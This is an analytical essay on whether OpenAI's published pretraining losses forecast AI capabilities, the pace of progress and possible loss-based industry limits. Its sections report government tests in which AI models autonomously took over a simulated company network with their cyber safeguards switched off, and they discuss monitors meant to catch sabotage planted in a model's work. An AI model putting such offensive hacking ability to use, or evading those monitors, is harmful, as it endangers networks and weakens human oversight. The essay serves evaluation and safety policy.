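Outsiders could hardly have made such a prediction, because OpenAI kept its losses private until November 2026. But OpenAI had the figures for years and has not published such a prediction either. The closest example is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which describes how OpenAI used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of short programming problems. OpenAI did forecast ability there, but only as a score on an existing test, and did not have to work out what new kind of ability would appear. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore right about new abilities, but too strong if it covers higher scores on existing tests.

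Labels like OpenAI's are easy to attach after the fact. Loss generally fell over the years and abilities generally grew, so the same labels would fit a chart of release dates or training costs about as well. To show that loss is the better guide, we would need cases where a newer model has a higher loss than an older one.

The one such case in OpenAI's series is GPT-4.5, whose loss of 0.876 in February 2025 almost matched the 0.871 of the models that OpenAI labelled practical programmers a year later. But later models with higher losses, such as o3, were more capable than GPT-4.5, so capability rose with release date rather than with falling loss.

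The choice of label also leaves a lot of room for judgment. The chart links written reasoning to GPT-4, which came out in 2023. But Wei and colleagues had already described in 2022 how large models do better on some problems when they write out their reasoning, and OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in late 2024. Someone could reasonably put the start of useful written reasoning at any of these points, which correspond to different losses.

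The labels show that an ability is achievable at a given loss. If OpenAI trains another base model that scores 0.76 on the same code, it should assume that similar post-training could make the model about as good at mathematics as GPT-6.2 Astra. It can't assume that a model at 0.80 lacks the ability, because better post-training might make up the difference. The loss thresholds from controlled studies don't settle whether that model lacks it, because they apply only to models with the same tokenizer and training data.

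### Three OpenAI models against a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has provided an outside check on the cybersecurity part of Pachocki's account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger security than earlier simulations and, unlike them, no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

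The table combines the models' losses from OpenAI's chart with the median times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Loss | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

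A technical fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The results fit the claim that cyber ability changed greatly once losses fell below 0.8, but they would fit a threshold anywhere between 0.783 and 0.828 equally well. They also don't count as a successful prediction, because OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cyber ability, "Critical", five days before Pachocki's post appeared.

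Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. These conditions make it hard to say what the models could do to a real company, but they matter less for comparing the three models, since all three faced the same network.

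AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failure doesn't show that a model with a loss of 0.828 can't break into such a network.

### Was the jump really so sudden?

Going from no successes to a success in every completed run looks like a sudden change, but some of this comes from the scoring, as it does on tests that count only perfect answers. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step works. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with the same probability, with no second attempts. The chance of completing the whole attack would be:

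| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Real models can go back and try again, so these figures are only illustrative. They show how a modest improvement in reliability can turn almost certain failure into likely success.

Tests that give partial credit show a large improvement but not a jump from zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks.

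| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already had considerable cyber skills, and GPT-6 Astra still failed every elite challenge, so a loss threshold for "cyber ability" would depend on which row of the table someone used to define it.

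Older models show the same problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed an earlier AISI simulation of an attack on a company network without active defences. GPT-5.5 has a loss of 0.848, so OpenAI's models could complete an attack on a weakly defended network well before their losses fell below 0.8.

### What post-training may have added

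GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models differ in more than loss. OpenAI gives each new model its own post-training, and the Astra models may also have a design that lets them do more computation before each token. The published results can't separate the effects of these differences.

Post-training is especially likely to matter for hacking. A typical successful GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days. In that time, a model has to keep track of its goal, notice when an approach has failed and try something else. AISI reported that both Astra models also formed hypotheses and built their own tools. Raschka also points to the influence of the harness, the software around a model that lets it run commands and use tools. Pretraining loss reflects neither post-training nor the harness.

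GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.022 lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its median attack cost 61% less. This could mean that a small fall in loss makes a model much more efficient. It could equally mean that OpenAI's later post-training taught the model to waste less effort, or that the model costs less to run. The post-training explanation is a serious possibility because Ivanov found that open-weight models improve considerably even when base-model loss stays the same.

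### Hacking ability also grew while loss was flat

The period before 2026 is a harder test for loss as a warning, because OpenAI's models improved while their losses changed little. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the cyber time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This horizon covers only hacking tasks and here requires an 80% success rate.

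Doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold in a year. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's last model of 2025, the company's loss fell by 0.016, from 0.904 to 0.888. That is about a third of the drop between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI's estimate includes models from several companies, so the two trends don't cover exactly the same models. Even so, someone who watched only OpenAI's loss in 2025 would have concluded that little was happening while hacking ability was growing very quickly.

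This is the clearest evidence against treating a flat loss as reassurance. There is better evidence for treating a falling loss as a warning. According to The Decoder, AISI sees cyber ability as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and working independently. If that is right, models can gain dangerous hacking ability without developers aiming for it, and a large fall in loss will probably increase that ability because it makes models better in general.

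### Does hazardous knowledge follow general ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They gave each model a single capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. One safety benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. More capable models generally answered more of these questions correctly.

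The result supports the claim that dangerous abilities grow as loss falls, but indirectly, because Ren and colleagues measured capability with benchmarks instead of loss. Two correlations in a chain don't always add up to a third. If x, y and z are measured on the same models, the correlation between x and z must satisfy

$$r_{xz} \;\ge\; r_{xy}\,r_{yz} - \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between how well a model compresses text and its benchmark scores, taken here as a measure of general ability. If general ability and hazardous knowledge had a correlation of 0.90 (an assumed figure), the correlation between compression and hazardous knowledge would be at least 0.68. If the first two correlations were only 0.70, the lower limit would be just below zero, so compression and hazardous knowledge might not be correlated at all.

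Such correlations are weaker among models of similar ability, so a large drop in loss is good evidence that a model knows more about hazardous subjects, but a small difference in loss between two leading models is very weak evidence. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect measure of danger, since helping someone build a weapon takes more than knowing facts about it.

### How a specific hazard can disappear from the average

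O'Brien and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that developers can deliberately separate general ability from hazardous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first used a list of suspicious terms and a trained classifier to remove documents about dangerous biology from the training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but not noticeably worse on unrelated tasks.

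The gap also persisted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models were far more resistant to relearning the material than models whose safeguards were added in post-training.

Average loss would probably not reveal such a difference. Suppose dangerous biology makes up one in 10,000 tokens of a broad test text, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by one nat. The average then rises by only 0.0001 nats. The drop in loss from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was 450 times as large. OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase, which presumably contains no dangerous biology.

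By the same arithmetic, training a model on a large amount of hazardous material could make it much more dangerous in one area while barely changing its average loss.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when researchers gave it to them, as a search tool might. So a model that has never learned a subject isn't necessarily safe if it can read about it.

### Measuring loss on text about the hazard

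Measuring loss separately on text from the hazardous field is more sensitive. Paloma does this for ordinary kinds of text.

A raw loss on hazardous text would mostly reflect general ability, so evaluators would need to compare it with what they would expect from a model of the same quality. They could measure many ordinary models on general biology and on hazardous biology, and fit a curve from one loss to the other. The difference between a new model's measured loss and the curve would then be the signal:

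$$\Delta = L_{\text{hazard}} - f(L_{\text{general}})$$

Here f is the fitted curve. The hypothetical example below gives the losses, in bits per byte, of three models that are equally good at general biology.

| Model | General biology | Expected on hazardous text | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Filtered training data | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
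| Extra training on the hazard | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 |

The third model would deserve a closer look, even though its general loss gives no reason for concern. Evaluators could run this test on a base model before post-training and long agent tests. They would have to keep the hazardous text secure, and could report only the scores.

The method could fail in several ways:

- Unfamiliar formatting could raise the loss without any lack of knowledge, as it did for scientific papers in Paloma.
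- A long document teaches the model as it reads. The loss on later passages may show how well the model uses what it has just read, so short passages are a better test of what it learned in training.
- Loss mixes accuracy with confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

The last problem could hide a hazard. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, Model A might be right 80% of the time and always assign its chosen answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.50 nats. Model B might be right 85% of the time but always assign its choice 99%. Its average loss would be higher, at 0.70 nats, because each mistake adds so much loss. Model B is more accurate but looks less dangerous if judged by loss alone, so evaluators should check accuracy as well.

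Direct evidence that falling loss warns of dangerous capabilities is missing. No AI developer appears to have published losses on hazardous text for a series of models together with tests of what the finished models could do. Studies of ordinary topics make it plausible that loss on hazardous text would fall as a model's hazardous knowledge grows. They provide much less evidence about whether loss would track a model's ability to plan and carry out an attack, which depends heavily on post-training and tools.

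### Can anyone name the next abilities?

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, describes this range as an extrapolation and notes that Pachocki doesn't know which abilities might appear. Pachocki adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. That is 0.032 above the top of the range, a smaller gap than the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

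The forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because almost any impressive result at 0.69 could count as a transformative ability. A useful forecast would specify a test, a score and a loss before training begins. For example, OpenAI could predict that a model at 0.70 will take over a network like Zero Energy in at least half of its attempts while a security team defends it. If several such forecasts came true, that would answer Yudkowsky's objection.

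For known hazards, direct tests currently give a more specific warning than loss does. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's earlier, easier attack simulation. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anyone tracking completed steps could see models getting closer before one finished. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber ability.

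Direct tests haven't given reliable dates, however. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the cyber time horizon's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and newer models then exceeded even that faster trend.

Loss is more useful when nobody has a suitable test. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, but a large drop in loss suggests that a model has improved in ways they may not have considered. Developers can also forecast loss before training a model, so they could use an expected drop to decide when to search more widely for new abilities, though they couldn't tell from the forecast which abilities they would find.

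## What do loss trends say about the pace of AI progress?

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AI as a whole isn't improving seven times faster, and capability scores show no matching change. Much of the fall probably comes from OpenAI catching up after a long period in which its base models hardly improved, although AI-assisted research may also have helped. The pace of progress is also hard to judge from loss, because each fall of the same size takes a larger improvement in training than the last.

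### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published the base-model losses of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table shows some of the points from OpenAI's chart.

| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 |
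| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 0.871 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | Not released | 0.732 |

OpenAI had used this kind of measure before, so it didn't pick it to suit its 2026 results. It used loss on its own code to forecast GPT-4's performance, and Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 by held-out internal data of this kind instead of public benchmarks. The text used for the 2026 results may be newer, though. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the losses come from OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset". If that dataset contains code written after GPT-4's training, it includes libraries and conventions that the older models never saw, which makes them look worse than they were at predicting the code of their own time.

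The 13 points are also effectively fewer than 13 separate measurements. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within 0.002 of one another, probably because they share the same base model or nearly the same one. On a chart of release dates they look like a year without progress, but OpenAI may have built all three from one pretraining run.

For METR, Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

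$$L(t) = a - b\,t - c\,\max(0,\;t-\tau)$$

Here t is the release date in years and τ is the date of the break. Loss falls by b per year before the break and by b + c per year after it. In the best fit, the break is in February 2026, and loss falls by 0.022 per year before it and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the internal model, which would probably have made the second line steeper.

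The ratio of the recent rate of loss decline to the earlier rate is much less certain than it looks. Techkoll reports METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Most of the uncertainty comes from the earlier rate, which depends on the starting model. Loss fell by 0.127 in about 11 months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.14 a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, it fell by only 0.009 a year, which would make the recent rate about 15 times as fast. Starting from GPT-3.5 instead gives an earlier rate of about 0.03 a year, which lowers the ratio by a factor of about three, to between four and five.

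Some of the fall in early 2026 also just reversed an earlier rise. GPT-5.2 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.4, a year after GPT-4.5, was only 0.005 below it. GPT-5.5, at 0.848, was the first OpenAI base model with a loss clearly lower than GPT-4.5's.

### Capability scores without a break

According to Techkoll, METR thinks a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. METR therefore had some reason to expect a matching break in the ECI and in its own index, the MCI, but neither index shows one.

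GPT-4.5 scored 10 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At the same ratio of points to loss, a rough calculation gives a gain of about 45 points for the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. But the best ECI score rises by only about 17 points a year. Some of GPT-4.5's lead must have come from nine months of better post-training, so the true ratio is lower, but it would have to be much lower to explain the difference.

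METR's explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Another possibility is that the fall in loss on OpenAI's code overstates how much OpenAI's models improved on everything else.

Capability data nonetheless show fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of AI models on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. This fast growth was already under way before OpenAI's losses began to drop.

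### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's appeared, and METR then updated its analysis. According to Techkoll's summary, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. METR doesn't compare the two series directly because the companies use different test data.

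This comparison covers only two companies, but it is the most useful evidence so far about what happened at OpenAI, because a cause that affected the entire industry should have bent both curves by similar amounts.

### Why equal falls in loss are not equal progress

A straight line on a chart of losses does not represent a steady rate of improvement. Under a typical scaling law, the reducible loss shrinks as a power of compute, L = E + kC^(−α), where E is the irreducible loss. Solving for compute gives

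$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

C here is effective compute, the computing power an older training method would need to match a given model. It grows when a developer uses more computing power or finds a way to use it better.

OpenAI has not published α or the irreducible loss, E, for its test code, so the table assumes α = 0.15 and uses two guesses for E. It shows how much effective compute must grow for each 0.05 fall in loss.

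| Fall in loss | If E is 0.50 | If E is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 0.86 | 2.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.86 to 0.81 | 2.7 times | 6.1 times |
| 0.81 to 0.76 | 3.2 times | 12 times |
| All three steps | 21 times | 310 times |
| 0.76 to 0.71 | 4.2 times | 57 times |

The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The published losses are equally consistent with a 21-fold improvement in training and a 310-fold one. The estimate also depends on the exponent α. With α = 0.10 and E = 0.50, the improvement would be about 95-fold.

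The table also shows why METR's second line shouldn't be extended very far. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.65 in under nine months. If E were 0.65, reaching that loss would take unlimited compute, so the line would have to flatten well before then.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That chart would show whether OpenAI used much more compute in 2026 or got much more out of the same amount. With enough points at different scales, someone could also use it to estimate E.

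### An earlier attempt to measure progress by loss

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tries to turn losses into a rate of progress by estimating how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same loss as an older one. It uses results published from 2012 to 2023 on three standard texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the information needed for the analysis.

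Their method adds the calendar to the scaling law. They assumed that a parameter or a training token becomes more useful every year, as if the developer had more of them:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective parameters and effective data double, effective compute doubles in

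$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

For example, doubling times of 12 months for parameters and 28 months for data would give 8.4 months for compute. This matches the study's central estimate, which has a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. By that estimate, better methods halved the compute needed for a given loss roughly every eight months. Growth in compute contributed even more to the improvement.

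Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of their formula. Most, including the one they preferred, set the irreducible loss (E) to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. They report that this made little difference to the doubling time. In OpenAI's series, however, setting E to zero would reduce the improvement from 21-fold or 310-fold to 3.3-fold.

The main figure from this work is that training became about 22,000 times more efficient in eleven years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so a set whose individual gains multiplied to 21.7 times gave only a 7.9-times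 gain when combined. With generous allowances for what they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text in order and keep a running memory. Transformers replaced them and have an advantage that grows with compute. In these experiments, that advantage rose from 7.9 times at a weak level of performance to 29 times at a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern and could account for a gain of 3,360 times. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the later correction in how developers balance model size and data. The team's models had at most 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. The team also cites Whitfill, who argues that a bias in the historical data inflated the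 original estimate about tenfold.

So the eight-month estimate mainly describes what the largest developers achieved while their compute was growing fast. It doesn't work well as a general law that ideas arrive at a steady pace. If the most valuable ideas help only at large scale, a developer that stops scaling up will also seem to stop having good ideas, and will benefit from several at once when it resumes scaling.

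### What caused the break in 2026?

gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, believes something close to this happened. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and used computing power it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. The timing works, since gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates.

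gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. The size of the earlier stall supports gw. With α = 0.15 and either guess for E, OpenAI's effective compute grew only 1.5 to 2 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of 33 months. At the historical rate, better methods alone would have multiplied it about 15 times.

The longer-term trend supports the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. Combined with a doubling in efficiency every 8.4 months, this means effective compute has grown 11 times a year. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, including the entire 2026 drop, OpenAI's effective compute grew 2.3 to 4.8 times a year under the same assumptions. A smaller exponent would raise these figures, to 10.5 times a year with α = 0.10 and E = 0.65. Even then, the 2026 drop would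 only bring OpenAI back to the old trend.

The competing explanation that worries people most is that AI agents have begun to speed up AI research. METR looked for direct evidence of this at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the matter for outsiders. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it contained information that could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The assessment also concerns a different company.

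The timing makes it less likely that AI assistance caused the first part of the fall. A base model in a product from March 2026 must have started training by late 2025, and most of the research behind it would be older. AI agents were much weaker then, though they could have contributed far more to the Astra models. nostalgebraist similarly doubts that agents caused Anthropic's jump in capability scores, because OpenAI's earlier jump came when no one thought agents were good enough to explain it.

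Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement, and objects that newer models train more heavily on code. The shift towards code could matter a good deal, because changing the training data of the small models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained moved the loss on some texts by more than a nat, while OpenAI's loss fell by only an eighth of a nat in 2026. Ivanov found that the kind of text made little difference to the link between loss and capability scores in open-weight models, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's models improved as much on prose as on code.

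Mowshowitz doubts that the chart is an artefact but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted to having only a small amount of held-out data. Random error from a small sample can't explain the break. All the models are tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Even with only 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.005. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the real error would be larger, but the drop of 0.127 is about 25 times that estimate. The greater risk is that a small sample from one company's codebase is unrepresentative, perhaps because newer models have trained on more code in a similar style.

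The explanations make different predictions, which further data could test.

| Explanation | Anthropic's loss in 2026 | OpenAI's loss on prose | OpenAI's loss after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Falls faster too | Falls faster too | Keeps falling fast |
| Delayed scale-up | Little change | Falls faster too | Slows after catching up |
| More code in training | Depends on Anthropic's data | Falls much less | Slows once the mix settles |

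Anthropic's modest speed-up is roughly what we would expect if OpenAI was mostly catching up and a second, smaller factor sped up both companies. AI assistance and the general growth in computing power are both reasonable candidates for that factor. OpenAI could test the third explanation by scoring the same 13 models on prose.

### The Direct Approach

Forecasters have also tried to use loss to predict when AI will transform the economy. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed what Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It is based on the idea that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert.

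Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of tokens a judge needs to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after reading each token. The better the model imitates people, the less evidence each token provides, so the judge needs more tokens. If a chess program had a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster, for example, most games would end before the grandmaster could tell whether the opponent was a person or a program.

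Information theory supplies the link to loss. If the irreducible loss equals the true entropy of human text, the reducible loss is the average evidence per token available to a perfect judge. For a required confidence γ, this gives approximately

$$k \approx \frac{s\,(2\gamma-1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{L-E}$$

The factor s is the "slowdown", which allows for the fact that a human judge misses most of the clues a perfect one would use. To get from a task to a quantity of compute, a forecaster then:

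1. chooses how long a model's output must remain indistinguishable from an expert's, which fixes k;
2. estimates the slowdown s;
3. solves the formula for the reducible loss;
4. uses a scaling law to find the compute that would achieve it.

For a text of 10,000 tokens, a slowdown of 50 and a confidence of 90%, the target reducible loss is 50 × 1.76 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0088 nats per token. A developer whose model has a reducible loss of 0.25 would have to cut it by a factor of about 28. With α = 0.15, that takes about 5 billion times as much compute.

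The answer is extremely sensitive to the guesses. A judge with a slowdown of 10 instead of 50 identifies the model sooner, so the reducible loss has to be five times lower, which takes about 46,000 times more compute at α = 0.15. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch AI's staff for estimates and took 10 to 289 as the central range for the slowdown. That range alone covers almost ten orders of magnitude in compute, and their range for k, from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens, adds eleven more. They proposed narrowing the slowdown range with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

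The method's assumptions are a more serious problem than its wide error bars. It extends a scaling law for one family of models and one dataset across many orders of magnitude, and treats the fitted constant E as the true entropy of human writing, although a different dataset or architecture would give a different constant. Scientific papers also differ from average web text, so a scaling law for one may not hold for the other. An important new paper is by definition unlike earlier papers, so a model could imitate the literature convincingly without being able to add to it.

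Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged the biggest limitation, which is that a system can be competent without imitating humans. For example, a program can play Go brilliantly in a style no human would use. Their result is therefore a soft upper bound on the compute needed, and they called their estimate for transformative AI highly speculative.

Epoch AI later built an interactive model that combined the bound with trends in algorithms and compute to produce a distribution of dates. It interpreted the results as suggesting that AI would probably have dramatic effects on science and economic growth within several decades if the trends continued. It warned readers not to treat the results as the authors' overall view, but the distribution is still easy to read as a forecast, even though it comes from an upper bound.

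Events since then suggest that the bound is very loose. Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to reach a loss of 0.68, so GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, must have a reducible loss of at least 0.08. With a slowdown of 50, a human expert should need no more than about 1,100 tokens to tell its code from OpenAI's own. By the standards of the Direct Approach, a model at this loss is far from transformative. Yet overfeed.news reports that, according to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, and a proof can be correct without looking like a mathematician wrote it.

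### Will pretraining advance faster from 2027?

Pachocki thinks OpenAI's models might soon advance pretraining as they have advanced mathematics. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI considers "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements as soon as 2027" conceivable. One argument for this is that models with a loss of about 0.76 can produce original mathematics, and much of the research on training methods is mathematical.

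However, testing a new training method requires training models, whereas a mathematician or an AI agent can often check a proof without running an experiment. This is a serious obstacle because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the improvements that mattered most in the past looked modest in small models and showed their full value only with far more compute. Ten thousand agents can propose ten thousand methods in a day, but no company can test each of them in a full-size training run. Agents might still help by designing better small experiments or by finding the many minor efficiency gains that human researchers never pursued.

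The recent trend is weak evidence about Pachocki's warning. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should now fall more slowly unless there is a new source of improvement. The table shows when a released OpenAI model would reach a loss of 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, at three rates of decline from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

| Rate | Fall per year | Date at 0.70 |
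|---|---|---|
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | April 2027 |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 | Spring 2028 |
| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | Summer 2029 |

The last date is almost certainly too late, because OpenAI already has an internal model at 0.732. The first date depends on the line staying straight, which becomes less likely as loss approaches its floor.

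Even a sharp acceleration in AI progress could be hard to see on a chart of losses. Suppose researchers doubled the efficiency of training five times in 2027, compared with the historical average of about 1.4 doublings a year, and OpenAI used the same amount of compute as before. That 32-fold gain would lower the loss from 0.761 to 0.655 if the irreducible loss is 0.50, but only to 0.716 if it is 0.65. In the second case, loss would fall more slowly than it did in 2026, even though training methods were improving more than three times as fast as their historical average. Outsiders could recognise such a change only if OpenAI published the training compute used to reach each loss.

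## Could AI developers base shared limits on pretraining loss?

Pretraining loss could be part of a shared limit on AI development, but a limit based on loss alone would be easy to get around. Developers can forecast loss before they train a model, and it captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power ignores. But developers could still improve their models through post-training, and they would have reason to make their base models look worse than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to combine several measures, and they disagree mainly about how heavily to count loss.

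### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki's essay calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Better models have lower losses, so the limit would be a minimum loss, and developers would commit not to train a model below it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), this commitment would last until developers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. An industry standard would define both the first limit and the milestone.

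In a hypothetical agreement, developers might promise not to train a model to a loss below 0.70 until their monitoring software catches 99% of the sabotage attempts that outside testers plant in a model's work. They could then train down to 0.67, where they would have to meet a harder milestone before going lower.

This limit would last until the milestone was reached, unlike a fixed-length pause, which would end whether or not safety research had succeeded. That fits Pachocki's main worry, which is that AI could start driving fundamental advances in training methods in 2027 and that monitoring wouldn't keep up.

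Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki also wants labs to agree on testing methods and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki hopes for tools that include a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki gave no value or starting date for the first limit.

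Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes:

- Losses are hard to compare across labs.
- A loss doesn't correspond to any evaluation that a developer can act on. A fall from 0.76 to 0.73 doesn't show which safeguard to add.
- Loss misses progress outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach.

It is hard to choose a limit because the irreducible loss is unknown. Under the scaling-law assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's series (an exponent of 0.15), lowering the loss from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 would take about 6 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.50, and about 200 times as much if it is 0.65. A limit of 0.70 could therefore start to constrain developers within months or have little effect for years.

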